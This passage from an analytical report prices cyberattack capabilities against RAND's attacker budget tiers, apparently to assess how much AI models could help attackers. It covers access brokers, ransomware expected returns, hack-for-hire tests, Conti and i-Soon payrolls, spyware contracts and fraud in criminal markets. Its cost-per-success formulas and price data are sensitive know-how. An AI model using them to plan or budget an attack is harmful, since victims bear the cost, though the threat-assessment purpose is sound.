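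The speed of these handovers suggests that the groups arrange them in advance. The median time between the first break-in and the handover to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The first group increasingly installs the second group's preferred malware during the break-in.

An assessor who doesn't know what a particular affiliate paid can at least estimate the most it could sensibly have paid. On Murray and colleagues' most likely values for attacks on small companies, a group that is already inside has about a 10.7% chance of getting as far as encrypting the victim's systems. If 31% of victims pay, the chance of a ransom is about 3.3%. The affiliate's 80% of the median ransom is $111,900, so one purchased access is worth about $3,700 on average, before any other costs:

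0.107 × 0.31 × $111,900 ≈ $3,700

If the broker has also got the affiliate's malware running, the affiliate can skip a step that fails half the time in the same baseline, and the access is worth about $7,400. These figures are rough ceilings for a typical small company, and an affiliate might pay much more for access to a large one. They also use the median ransom, and a few very large ransoms could make the average higher.

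By the same arithmetic, an OC2 attacker who spends the whole $10,000 on access at $3,700 can afford two attempts and has about a 6% chance of collecting at least one ransom. At $500 per access, the invented price used earlier for stolen credentials, the attacker can afford 20 attempts and has about an even chance. The attacker can afford to start at either price, but at the higher one will almost certainly run out of money before collecting anything. Because most attempts fail, an assessor should check how many failures a budget covers as well as whether it covers one attempt.

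### Which way in attackers choose

Records of real breaches show which of these routes attackers use. Verizon's latest data covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from 2025. The figures for Mandiant's 2025 investigations come from Google (2026), Google Cloud and SecurityWeek.

| First way in | Verizon, 2025 report | Verizon, 2026 report | Mandiant, 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 20% | 31% | 32% |
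| Stolen or abused credentials | 22% | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing (email only for Mandiant) | 16% | 16% | 6% |
| Pretexting (Verizon) or voice phishing (Mandiant) | Not listed separately | 6% | 11% |
| Access from an earlier break-in | Not listed | Not listed | 10% |

Pretexting means inventing a story to win someone's trust, often over the phone. For example, a caller might persuade an IT help desk to reset a password. Verizon added pretexting to its list of entry routes this year, which explains part of the fall in credential abuse. Without that change, credential abuse would have been the entry route in 16% of breaches instead of 13%. It appeared at some stage in 39% of breaches, so an attacker who gets in with an exploit may still need stolen passwords to go further.

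Exploits are now the most common way for attackers to break in, according to Verizon's data, as they have been in Mandiant's for six years. Most of the flaws attackers use are old, so this doesn't necessarily mean they are paying zero-day prices. Verizon detected activity against some of the vulnerabilities that the US government lists as known to have been exploited. Attackers tried to exploit nearly half of these almost constantly, on an average of 96% of days, and only 20% of the ones under near-constant attack dated from 2024 or 2025. These figures count attempts, many of them probably automated, and don't measure how many succeeded.

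Slow patching keeps old exploits useful. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of the listed vulnerabilities found on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. An attacker with a working n-day exploit therefore has weeks to use it and doesn't need to buy a zero-day. *P* will often be the cost of an exploit for a known flaw, which may be zero if someone has published one.

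Ransomware groups rely on other people's break-ins more than attackers in general do. Mandiant found that an earlier compromise was the first way in for 30% of ransomware cases in 2025, up from 15% in 2024 and three times the share for all intrusions. That category includes handovers between partners as well as purchases, so 30% is not the share of groups that bought access. Still, many of these groups didn't have to find their own way in, so an AI model that finds vulnerabilities would save them less than it would save a group that works alone.

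The ranking depends on whose cases are counted. Cisco Talos (2026), another incident response team, found that phishing was the most common way attackers gained access in the first quarter of 2026. That quarter, it saw public administration attacked more than any other industry and saw no ransomware deployed. If records exist for the type of attacker and victim in the profile, an assessor should use those.

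### Criminal AI subscriptions

Criminals can also subscribe to AI services that promise to help with hacking. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes several that the security company found on underground forums in the first half of 2026. One offered unrestricted answers from $8 a month after 50 free queries. Another charged $100 a month for help with finding vulnerabilities, writing code and processing stolen data, and its seller told customers the price would rise. Group-IB (2026), another security company, lists some criminal AI tools at $30 to $200 a month.

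An OC1 amateur with $1,000 could afford any of these for several months. If they worked as advertised, sophisticated attacks would already be within almost anyone's budget. One seller claimed that its tool could turn a company's web address into a complete plan for a ransomware attack, with the exact commands for each step. Trellix couldn't verify that the tool did this reliably, or that the operator of the $8 service had trained its own model as claimed.

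The advertisement for the $100 service was more modest, warning buyers not to expect finished malware from a single request and saying that serious work required skill with AI. A forum user with a similar name published an exploit for WinRAR, a file compression program, and said that the service had generated it. The flaw appears to be one that researchers discovered in July 2025 and that several groups of attackers had already used. Even if the claim is true, the service produced only an n-day exploit, meaning one for a flaw that was already publicly known.

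Sophos was also cautious about such claims, describing AI tools on criminal marketplaces without validating what they could do. According to CSO Online (2026), the security company Halcyon counted 1,486 posts about AI tools on criminal channels, forums and markets in February 2026, up from 38 in December 2025. Some of the sellers took customers' money and delivered nothing. The increase shows that sellers expect demand, but not how many of the tools work.

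Trellix found better evidence for a service that uses AI to disguise malware from antivirus programs. Over five weeks, the service had regular updates, a public review and a dispute with a customer, and its operator reportedly turned away files it couldn't disguise. It looks like a real business with repeat customers, though the evidence doesn't show how often the disguise works.

ReliaQuest reports that criminals increasingly manipulate commercial AI models or switch to open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, instead of paying for dedicated criminal models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) reported that open-weight models were approaching the cyber capabilities of the leading companies' models, which gives attackers more options outside monitored services. Criminals also trade in stolen accounts. Trellix found one bulk buyer offering $0.50 to $35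 for a stolen login session on Anthropic's Claude, depending on the subscription and its remaining usage allowance. These are offers to thieves, so resellers would presumably charge more.

So far, criminals seem to use AI mainly for work they could already do or buy. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found in June that they were using it to speed up routine tasks, and hadn't taken up fully autonomous hacking systems as expected. In Verizon's data, when attackers used AI to develop malware and tools, the median case involved a technique for which 55 known malware programs already existed. Less than 2.5% of the cases involved techniques with one known example or none. By the price rule, most of this help saves attackers time or money on tools that were already available. But Verizon's data stops in November 2025, so it provides little evidence of what attackers could do with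 the much stronger models released since then.

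## What hired intruders cost and how often they deliver

An attacker who can't use a rented tool can try to pay someone else to do the whole job. RAND's levels describe attackers by both their money and their people, but an attacker with money can hire people. If a client with $10,000 can reliably hire a skilled intruder, that client can do more than the one broadly capable person in the OC2 profile. How well hiring works depends on the kind of seller. Freelancers break into single accounts, gangs and contractors employ salaried staff, and spyware companies sell governments a finished service.

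### Hiring someone to break into a mailbox

The best test of these services is several years old. For *Hack for Hire* (2019), Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues posed as customers and tried to hire 27 services to break into 34 Gmail accounts. The accounts belonged to invented people, each with a website, a Facebook profile and an inbox full of plausible messages. Google agreed to the experiment in writing and logged every attempt to sign in. Each account had two-factor authentication, which requires a code sent to the owner's phone as well as a password.

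Mirian and colleagues contacted 27 hacking services. Ten never replied, and nine declined the job, some saying that they no longer broke into Gmail although their advertisements still offered it. Three asked for money and did nothing. The remaining five carried out attacks, and the researchers gave them eleven contracts in all.

| Service | Contracts | Advertised price | Price paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
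| A | 3 | $230, later $460 | $307 and $460 | Got into two accounts |
| B | 2 | $383 | $383 | Got into one account |
| C | 2 | $92 | $100 | Supplied one password, but never signed in |
| D | 2 | $77 | Nothing | Failed twice |
| E | 2 | $123 | $383 | Got into one account |

Sellers got into the account in four of the eleven contracts, at an average price of $383. Service C asked for more money to get past the phone code, took it and stopped answering. The services asked for no payment when they admitted failure, so customers lost little besides time in most failed contracts. Advertised prices were a poor guide to what customers were charged. Service E charged three times its advertised price, and one seller raised its price from $307 to $690 after learning that the account had two-factor authentication.

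These results probably overstate how often the sellers succeed. Mirian and colleagues played victims who fell for the messages, typed in their passwords and sometimes handed over the phone code. They acknowledge that the attacks succeeded partly because of this. The experiment shows which services would attack and could get into an account once the victim had made the necessary mistakes, but not how often real people make them.

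The experiment let Google recognize sign-in attempts by services A, B and E. Google then found 372 real users' accounts that these services had targeted over seven months in 2018. It had asked for a phone code in 68% of cases, and the attackers supplied a valid one 34% of the time. In another 19% it asked only for the owner's phone number, which they got right 52% of the time. The overall success rate was therefore between about 33% and 46%, depending on how many of the other checks the attackers passed. These records leave out people who never gave the attackers their password, so the share of orders that succeeded was lower.

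The prices also give some indication of how hard accounts are to break into. Service A's price for a Gmail account rose from $123 in 2017 to $384 in October 2018, while the five services were charging $54 to $77 for an account with the Russian provider Mail.ru. Mirian and colleagues suggest that better defenses make each attempt more expensive, and that as the number of customers shrinks, fewer people share the seller's fixed costs. They considered the trade a niche, with an average of 13 targets a week across the three services.

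There appears to be no newer controlled test. The closest thing is *Inside the global hack-for-hire industry* (2022), an undercover investigation by The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Its reporters posed as corporate investigators and met hackers in India. One hacker said he charged $3,000 to $20,000 for each email account, and another said he charged $10,000 to $15,000 per job. Even the lowest of these prices was nearly eight times the average in the earlier experiment, possibly because the hackers' clients included private investigators targeting particular people.

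But the hackers were trying to win business. The first told the reporters that he had hacked more than 500 accounts, but when they later approached him for comment, he said the number was 100 and that he had been "blowing my own trumpet". He also admitted to failures, including attempts to get into a murdered billionaire's mailbox and obtain a hotel owner's bank details. His prices are asking prices, and nobody checked what he delivered.

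### Conti's payroll

A client who wants access to more than an email account needs a team. The best record of what criminal teams earn comes from Conti, a ransomware group whose internal chats a Ukrainian researcher leaked in February 2022. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) quotes a message in which a manager known as Mango listed his monthly wage bill.

| Team | People | Monthly pay | Average per person |
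|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence from open sources | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team, one member yet to start | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

The security company Secureworks also counted 81 people on the payroll, with an average salary of $1,800, according to Packet Storm's *This is how much the average Conti hacking group member earns*. The two figures match so closely that they probably come from the same message and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Packet Storm compares the salary with an estimated $540 a month for the average Russian household.

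Most Conti employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, according to Krebs on Security (2022), but skilled people could earn more. When critics on the forums accused Conti of recruiting "galley slaves" at $2,000, Mango defended the group's job advertisements by pointing to programmers who earned $5,000 to $10,000. Leaders made far more, and Gray and colleagues traced $1.2 million to one of them and $470,000 to Mango, though they describe both totals as incomplete.

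At Conti's average salary, 100 people would cost about $2.2 million a year. Even if RAND's $10 million budget for an OC4 operation has to cover salaries, nearly $8 million would be left for everything else.

Some of Conti's staff accepted ordinary pay because they didn't know they were working for criminals. The group recruited through mainstream job sites, and managers gave evasive answers when employees asked why they were paid in cryptocurrency. People who know the work is criminal may want more money for the risk, and Packet Storm notes that when recruits found out, the group might offer them far more than local salaries to stay. An employer may therefore have to hide the nature of the job to pay wages as low as Conti's.

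### i-Soon's wages and fees

Conti's records show what the gang paid its workers, but they include no client fees because its income came from its victims. For i-Soon, the Chinese contractor, both workers' pay and client fees are public. According to Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, someone leaked more than 570 of i-Soon's files, images and chat messages in February 2024, including staff lists and contract records.

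Most of i-Soon's security assessment and software staff earned 5,600 to 9,000 yuan (about $790 to $1,270) a month in 2022, Blitz Quotidiano reports. That is somewhat less than Conti paid. Most employees had a vocational qualification instead of a university degree, according to *Chinese hacking industry linked to the state through connections, alcohol, and sex* (Kang and Soo, 2024).

The fee figures come mainly from American prosecutors, who announced charges against i-Soon's staff and two Chinese police officers in March 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* alleges that i-Soon charged China's security and police ministries the equivalent of $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it successfully hacked, and more if it also analyzed the contents. The company worked with at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries, and sometimes broke in on its own initiative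 and then looked for a buyer.

Some of i-Soon's other fees were surprisingly low. According to an analyst quoted in an Associated Press article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the leaked documents show i-Soon charged $55,000 to hack Vietnam's economy ministry, which is less than its top price for one inbox. A contract with police in Hebei province was worth about $40,000.

i-Soon didn't always deliver. In October 2017, according to the indictment, its employees targeted more than a hundred email accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and got into none. Kang and Soo report that sales staff heard complaints about the quality of the stolen data and had trouble collecting payment. In this trade, the seller seems to have carried much of the risk of failure, since it charged for an inbox only after getting in and then might not get its money.

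i-Soon's lowest fee per inbox was at least twenty-six times the average in Mirian and colleagues' experiment. The two fees buy different things. A freelancer takes on an ordinary person and delivers a password or a copy of the mail. i-Soon's targets included government agencies and prominent dissidents, and its clients wanted the Chinese state's involvement hidden. A client who needs that can't assume that a $383 freelancer will provide it.

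### Why wages understate what a client pays

An i-Soon employee paid 9,000 yuan a month would need eight months to earn the price of a $10,000 inbox and nearly five years to earn that of a $75,000 one. Multiplying likely hours by wages would therefore give an estimate far below these fees. Yet Blitz Quotidiano reports that i-Soon was losing money and falling behind on payments to its subcontractors.

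The difference went partly on finding customers. i-Soon's executives paid for banquets, drinking and karaoke with officials. To win the Hebei contract they also paid an intermediary tens of thousands of yuan, which was at least 7% of its value. Failed attacks cost money too, because the company had to recover that money from the ones that succeeded:

price per success = (wages + other costs per attempt) ÷ success rate + profit

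Suppose two employees, each paid $1,267 a month, spend a month on each target, other costs equal their wages, and one attempt in four succeeds. The wage is a real figure, and the other inputs are assumed. Each attempt then costs $5,068, so each success must bring in $20,272 to break even. Wages for the successful attempt are $2,534, an eighth of that amount.

An AI model that did the two employees' work for free would halve the cost per success, to about $10,100. So would a model that saved no labor but doubled the success rate, and an assessor who measures only the hours saved will miss that effect.

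Gray and colleagues traced $31.2 million in Conti's expenses, excluding affiliates' shares of the ransoms. Of this, $21.9 million went to addresses used for salaries, $3.8 million to addresses used for reimbursements, and the rest to addresses used for both, so salaries made up between 70% and 88% of the traced spending. The security company BreachQuest put Conti's spending on salaries, tools and services at about $6 million a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Conti Group Spent $6m on Salaries, Tools and Services in a Year*. Mango's payroll comes to under $1.8 million a year, which would understate the cost of running Conti by a factor of more than three.

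Bad management also raised the group's costs. Krebs on Security describes constant recruiting to replace low-level staff who left, and repeated pleas for small sums to renew servers and domain names. One employee reported that the group had forgotten to pay for a domain and had probably lost control of infected computers as a result.

Lawful security work is much more expensive. i-Soon called its hacking "penetration testing" in its documents, but real penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their clients generally pay for the testers' time whether or not they get in, whereas i-Soon charged per success. For a rough idea of the labor cost, Google DeepMind's survey of attack costs assumed $500,000 a year for a security specialist, or about $2,000 per working day. A testing firm that employed such a person would have to charge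 clients more than that. At $2,000 a day, the price of i-Soon's cheapest inbox would buy five days' work, and the price of its most expensive would buy about seven and a half weeks'.

The choice of wage can change an assessment's conclusion. The survey priced five months of work preparing a major attack's malicious code at $206,700. At Conti's average wage, the same five months would cost about $9,000. The American salary puts the work far beyond an OC2 budget, while the Russian one puts it just inside. A criminal group would probably have to pay well over $9,000, though, because a low-paid tester can't do in five months what a Google specialist can. An assessor should therefore start with pay in the attacker's own labor market and raise the estimate to allow for lower skill.

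### Spyware as a finished service

Governments with money but few hackers can buy the whole capability from spyware companies, which supply the exploits, the program that runs on the target's phone and the system for reading what it collects. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, the AI-written compilation used earlier, gathers contracts and offers from press reports and leaks.

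| Sale or offer | Price | What the fee covered |
|---|---|---|
| NSO Group's leaked price list, 2016 | $500,000 plus $650,000 | Installation, then ten iPhones or Android phones |
| The same list, further targets | $150,000 to $800,000 | 10 to 100 more phones |
| Mexican agencies to NSO, 2011–2018 | $61 million | 31 contracts for its Pegasus spyware |
| Ghana's communications regulator, 2015 | $8 million | Pegasus, through a reseller that paid NSO $5.5 million |
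| Sudan's intelligence service to Hacking Team, 2012 | €960,000 | The company's full surveillance system |
| Intellexa, about 2021 to 2022 | €8 million to €13.6 million | Offers for its Predator spyware, the cheaper one described as iPhone access |

On NSO's price list, the first ten phones cost $1.15 million, or $115,000 each. Most of that price was for getting started, so another 100 phones cost only $8,000 each. A customer who bought all 110 would pay $1.95 million, or less than $18,000 per phone. That is less than i-Soon charged for most inboxes, but the customer would have to commit nearly $2 million first.

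NSO could charge this little because it sold the same exploits many times. In September 2016, the broker Zerodium was offering $1.5 million for one iPhone exploit, more than NSO charged to install its whole system and watch ten phones. Ellis describes commercial surveillance as a vendor spreading the cost of one exploit chain over many governments and charging them recurring fees. Those fees partly pay for maintenance, which Ellis estimates costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months on well-defended phones. A government that bought the exploit outright would have to pay for that maintenance itself.

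Mexico's $61 million is the government's own figure and averages about $2 million a contract. That average may mislead, because according to the compilation, the Attorney General's Office alone signed for $32 million in 2014. If the total includes that contract, the other thirty averaged less than $1 million. The compilation doesn't give the number of phones, so the total can't yield a price per target. Buying through a reseller can also raise the price considerably, as in Ghana's purchase, where the reseller added 45% to NSO's price.

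The Intellexa figures are the least certain. The compilation also lists a €16 million Predator offer for unlimited infections, with ten phones monitored at once, and a €16 million proposal from another company, Candiru, which it describes as having the same structure. Both entries may come from one document attributed to both companies. The compilation's addendum lists Intellexa's charge as about €9,000 per successful infection, plus €3 million to make infections persist and €1.2 million for use in five more countries. If these prices are right, the extras could cost as much as hundreds of infections.

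These contracts are good evidence that a state can buy phone surveillance for a few million dollars without employing exploit developers, but poor evidence about criminals, because the vendors say they sell only to governments. One of the hackers the Bureau interviewed did claim to have NSO's code. An Amnesty International researcher confirmed that it was a "deconstructed" version of Pegasus, but said a hacker would still have to repackage it and build a system to receive the data. NSO denied its code had leaked.

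### How far fraud distorts the prices

Some prices for hired hacking are too low to be believable. In 2019, researchers led by the criminologist Michael McGuire contacted sellers on the dark web, and 40% of them offered to hack particular Fortune 500 companies, for $150 to $10,000 according to The Washington Times (2019). The lowest price was less than working services had recently charged to hack one person's Gmail account.

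Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio explained such offers in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009). A thief who could easily turn a stolen account into $2,000 wouldn't sell it to a stranger for a few dollars. If the price is that low, either the goods are very hard to turn into money or the seller is a cheat. Buyers in an open criminal market can't tell which, and they can't go to the police if they're cheated.

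The cheats then drive out the honest sellers, as in the economist George Akerlof's account of used cars, where buyers who can't recognize a bad car won't pay the full price of a good one. Suppose a successful break-in is worth $1,000 to the buyer and costs an honest seller $400. If half the sellers are honest, a sensible buyer who has to pay in advance will offer at most $500, which still covers an honest seller's costs. If only a third are honest, the buyer will offer at most $333, so the honest sellers leave and only the cheats remain.

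Herley and Florêncio concluded that the underground economy has two tiers. Newcomers and cheats meet in the open tier, while competent criminals trade within closed groups of people they trust. Outsiders mostly see the open tier, and an analyst who adds up the prices advertised there will count goods that many buyers never receive.

There is evidence for this in newer markets too. Rapid7 (2026) found that many criminal AI services were short-lived, deceptive or just rebranded, and that some resold public models at inflated prices.

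Prices in closed markets also fit the theory. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) found a median price of $100 for hacking tools and related goods in *CrimeBB*, a collection of posts from underground forums. The median was $2,000 in a Russian market that vetted its members, apparently the forum that Allodi studied. The paper attributes the gap to vetting but notes that some of the cheap items were website subscriptions, so trust doesn't explain all of the twentyfold difference.

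Buyers in open markets have some protection against cheats, though. The most effective is to pay afterward, since a seller who never breaks in then earns nothing. Digital Shadows, a security company, found sellers offering to break into corporate email from $150, and ZDNet's *This dark web market is dedicated to compromising your emails* reports that some would take payment only after proving that they had got in.

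In Mirian and colleagues' experiment, a customer who refused to pay in advance would have avoided all three fraudulent services, since each asked for money before delivering anything. That customer would also have ruled out service A, which asked for half up front and got into more accounts than any other service.

Buyers can avoid that problem by using escrow. Four of the five services that attacked said they would work with a "guarantor", who holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Service D was one of the four and failed both times, so escrow can protect a buyer's money but doesn't ensure that the attack succeeds. Forum moderators had vetted services A, B and E, the only three that got into an account. Customer reviews are weaker evidence than vetting, because sellers can delete bad ones and write good ones themselves.

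Real sales also happen in some criminal markets where buyers and sellers are strangers. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023) tracked a market for stolen user profiles, which let a buyer impersonate the victim online. Between 10.5% and 14.7% of the 17,171 profiles in its sample sold, which implies roughly 18,000 to 25,000 sales across the market. Customers probably wouldn't keep buying that many if most profiles were worthless. But more than 85% of the sampled profiles didn't sell, so an average of the advertised prices would mostly reflect profiles nobody bought.

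Herley and Florêncio were probably right about sellers who want money in advance from strangers, but probably too pessimistic about markets with escrow or payment on delivery. For an assessor, the terms of payment can matter more than the advertised price. When buyers pay only on success, the price covers the seller's failures, so $383 for a mailbox means about $383 for each mailbox opened. If Mirian and colleagues had paid $383 in advance for each of the eleven contracts and got the same four accounts, each account would have cost $1,053.

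## What budgets from $1,000 to $10 million buy

An attacker usually needs several of the goods and services priced so far. Even a simple phishing campaign takes a fake login page, a server to host it and a way of reaching victims. Several security firms have added up the prices of such components to estimate what a whole operation costs. Their totals are a useful starting point, but most leave out the money lost to failed attacks and dishonest sellers.

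### Deloitte's eight criminal businesses

The best-known attempt to estimate what criminal businesses cost to run is Deloitte's *Black-market ecosystem* (2018). Deloitte collected prices from popular underground sellers with credible reputations and clear pricing. It converted each price to a monthly figure, spreading one-off purchases over a year. It then identified the components that each of eight common criminal businesses needs and added up their lowest, average and highest prices.

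| Business | Low, per month | Average | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting passwords with phishing pages | $28 | $494 | $1,601 |
| Guessing passwords by brute force | $97 | $618 | $1,026 |
| Infostealers and keyloggers | $183 | $723 | $2,260 |
| Ransomware | $391 | $1,044 | $2,625 |
| Remote access tools | $182 | $1,116 | $2,596 |
| Selling stolen accounts | $68 | $1,311 | $3,025 |
| Malware that steals bank logins | $321 | $1,389 | $3,534 |
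| Several kinds of malware together | $544 | $1,691 | $3,796 |

Deloitte swaps the average and high figures for stolen accounts, presumably by mistake. It says in its summary that some businesses cost as little as $34 a month, but its lowest estimate is $28.

The prices date from 2017 and early 2018, so they are out of date. The monthly figures are also unsuitable for comparing with a budget, because they hide upfront costs. Deloitte counts one banking program's $15,000 source code as $1,250 a month. An attacker with $10,000 couldn't buy the code, but the monthly figures suggest they could run the average business of this type for seven months. Recorded Future, a security company that looked at upfront costs, put the license for such a program at $3,000 to $5,000 before any other expenses.

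Deloitte also left out labor and the chance of success. According to The Paypers' *Deloitte releases study on the cost of cybercrime operations*, the $34 business could return $25,000, and the most expensive up to $1 million a month. A return of more than 700 times the outlay can't be typical, or the people selling the components would run the business themselves, just as Herley and Florêncio's thief wouldn't sell a valuable account for a few dollars.

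### Later estimates

Positive Technologies' *Hack at all cost* (2019) estimated that the tools for a targeted attack would cost at least $55,000 for an attack on a bank and $500,000 for an espionage campaign. The espionage figure is based on a group with 26 custom malware programs and on the lowest advertised rate for having one written. It is therefore a price for contract programming, and a state with its own programmers would have different costs.

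The bank figure is more informative because Positive Technologies checked it against a real theft. In 2018 a group stole $930,000 from a Russian bank, using tools worth about $66,000. Turning stolen money into cash usually costs 15% to 50% of the amount stolen, which here would have been another $140,000 to $465,000. The thieves could pay that out of the proceeds, much as affiliates pay a ransomware service.

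In the same study, the price of a tool for building malicious documents that exploit one known flaw fell from $10,000 in 2017 to $400 in 2019. A commercial security-testing program cost $30,000 to $40,000 on the black market, although legitimate customers could license it for $3,500 a year. Its maker vetted customers strictly, which probably explains most of the difference.

The most similar recent study to Deloitte's also comes from Positive Technologies. Its analyst Dmitry Streltsov reviewed more than 20,000 messages from 40 sources, covering 2023 to the third quarter of 2024. He found that a beginner preparing a ransomware attack from scratch could spend as much as $20,000 on infrastructure, tools, services and advice. Economy Middle East's *Dark web cybercrime marketplace* reported this as "at least $20,000", turning a high estimate into a minimum. There doesn't appear to be an equivalent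 study with prices from 2025 or 2026.

Streltsov's figure is about nineteen times Deloitte's monthly average for ransomware. The gap doesn't show how much prices rose, because Deloitte spread purchases over a year and included no advice, while Streltsov's beginner buys everything at once and pays for help using it. Beginners can spend much less. Streltsov notes that leaked ransomware kits are still widely used, and that basic ransomware code has a median price of about $400 on one forum.

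### From a list of prices to the cost of a success

To get from component prices to the cost of a successful attack, an assessor has to allow for failures. The earlier calculation for failed AI runs works here too: divide *c*, the cost of the components used up in one attempt, by *p*, the attempt's chance of success. Tools that last for several attempts need separate treatment. If they cost *F* and the attacker makes *n* attempts:

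expected cost per success = (*F*/*n* + *c*) ÷ *p*

Suppose a ransomware affiliate pays $9,000 for tools that last 30 attempts, and $700 for access to each victim's network. Both sums are invented, though Streltsov found that 62% of access listings had asking prices below $1,000. Each attempt then costs $300 for tools and $700 for access, or $1,000 in total. A group already inside a small company's network has about a 3.3% chance of collecting a ransom, according to the earlier estimates. The affiliate therefore spends about $30,000 for each ransom collected, well below its $111,900 share of the median payment.

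An attacker with $10,000 is still unlikely to make that profit. After spending $9,000 on the tools, the attacker can afford only one access, which gives a 3.3% chance of a ransom. If the attacker can instead rent the same tools for $300 an attempt, the budget covers ten attempts, with about a 29% chance of at least one ransom (1 − 0.967¹⁰). The expected cost per ransom is $30,000 whether the attacker buys or rents the tools.

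Fraud requires the same price correction as fake exploit listings. A buyer who pays in advance spends price/*d* on average for each delivery, where *d* is the seller's chance of delivering. If the buyer pays on delivery, the price needs no correction. In the example, if half the access sellers cheat and all of them want payment in advance, each working access costs $1,400 and each ransom about $51,000. Escrow would prevent most of that loss. According to Streltsov, it usually costs about 4% of the sale, so if the asking price is the same with or without escrow, it is worth using whenever more than about 4% of sellers cheat.

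A more expensive service can cost less per success if it works more often. Streltsov found a seller who charged $70 to break into a Telegram account with a claimed 50% success rate, or $90 with a claimed 70%. If the claims are true and customers pay even when the break-in fails, each success costs an average of $140 with the cheaper service and $129 with the other. Deloitte describes a ransomware program whose price fell to $39 after antivirus software began detecting it, while the developers sold an updated version for $389. The old version costs less per success only if it still works more than about a tenth as often as the new one.

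The value of *p* is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. The 3.3% comes mostly from Murray and colleagues, whose model assumes that every step of an attack is essential and either succeeds or fails completely. A real attacker who can try two independent methods at one step, each with a 50% chance of working, gets past it 75% of the time. Attackers can also wait to buy later components until the earlier steps have worked, which makes failed attempts cheaper.

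### Four budgets

The table applies the method to RAND's budget ceilings for OC1 to OC4, with these assumptions:

- Attackers at the two lower levels don't pay themselves. The two higher levels pay their staff Conti's average wage of about $1,800 a month.
- The $1 million group works for six months and spends $250,000 on wages and running costs. Wages alone would be about $108,000, and estimates of Conti's other spending suggest a total between $123,000 and $370,000. At $10 million, a state covers the running costs.
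- Criminal services cost what sellers asked in the data already described, some of it from 2018. The buyer pays on success or through escrow.
- A ransomware attempt costs $1,000 with rented tools and has a 3.3% chance of producing a ransom.
- An exploit costs the most that the broker Crowdfense offers researchers, with no broker's margin, and the attacker can find a willing seller.

| Budget | What it buys | What it doesn't buy | What else the attacker needs |
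|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (OC1) | Access to one small organization, or break-ins to two personal mailboxes, or several months of a criminal AI service | Enough attempts to expect a ransom, or a credible zero-day | The skill to use the access, and a way to turn stolen data into money |
| $10,000 (OC2) | Ten ransomware attempts, or about 25 personal mailboxes, or one well-protected inbox at i-Soon's lowest fee | A beginner's full preparation at Streltsov's $20,000, or a credible zero-day | Experience in place of paid advice, a reputation with sellers, and something to live on |
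| $1 million (OC3) | Ten staff for six months, with either seven exploits for edge devices or more ransomware attempts than they could carry out | A full chain for a browser or phone | Sellers who will deal with criminals, reliable recruits, and months without arrest |
| $10 million (OC4) | 100 staff for a year and one iPhone chain, or, for a government, phone surveillance from a spyware company | A stock of phone chains, or decades of accumulated access | Existing infrastructure, capable managers, and the legal standing to buy from brokers |

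The purchases listed for each budget are alternatives. The first row also assumes that sellers will deal with a newcomer who has no reputation.

Money stops limiting a ransomware group at a budget somewhere between $10,000 and $1 million. At Murray and colleagues' rate of 200 attempts a year, a group makes about 100 attempts in six months. In the example, those attempts cost $100,000 and bring in about three ransoms. After paying for wages, running costs and the attempts, the group has $650,000 left, which it can't use for this kind of attack unless it recruits more people.

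The last row depends heavily on the assumed salary. At the $500,000 used in Google DeepMind's survey, $10 million would pay 20 specialists for a year and leave nothing for an exploit.

The budget ceilings are also open to dispute. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) set financial tiers by looking for clusters in what attackers had spent. Its boundaries are $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million, the same as RAND's except that RAND's second is $10,000. Much of the spending data concerns terrorist attacks, so it is weak evidence about hackers. But the difference in the second boundary matters a great deal here. A beginner with $50,000 could pay for Streltsov's $20,000 of preparation and still buy access 42 times at $700 each, which would give about a three-in-four chance of at least one ransom.

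An attacker with more time can also replace some purchases with their own work. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that its model adds little danger, gives an attacker with a $1,000 budget several weeks. RAND allows several days for the same budget.

### The $1 million budget at different exploit prices

The $1 million row depends most on what an exploit costs. The lowest documented price for a single zero-day with an identified buyer is the $39,000 that Hacking Team paid for an Adobe Flash exploit. Some exploits sold for less in the 2000s, such as the $4,000 Windows Metafile exploit, but less is known about who paid. The table shows how many exploits the group could buy with the $750,000 it has left after wages and running costs. The last column assumes that the group pays in advance and that half the sellers cheat. Deloitte thought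 that perhaps half or more of the zero-day advertisements it saw weren't credible.

| Exploit and source of the price | Price | Exploits, if all sellers deliver | Exploits on average, if half cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Flash, lowest documented sale | $39,000 | 19 | 9 |
| Adobe Flash with sandbox escape, Zerodium's offer in 2015 | $80,000 | 9 | 4 |
| Edge device, Crowdfense's highest offer | $100,000 | 7 | 3 |
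| Chrome chain, Crowdfense's offer | $1.5 million | 0 | 0 |
| iPhone chain, Crowdfense's highest offer | $7 million | 0 | 0 |

With $1 million, the group could buy 19 exploits at the lowest sale price but none at the highest offer. Operation Zero offered $20 million for one phone exploit chain, 20 times the group's budget.

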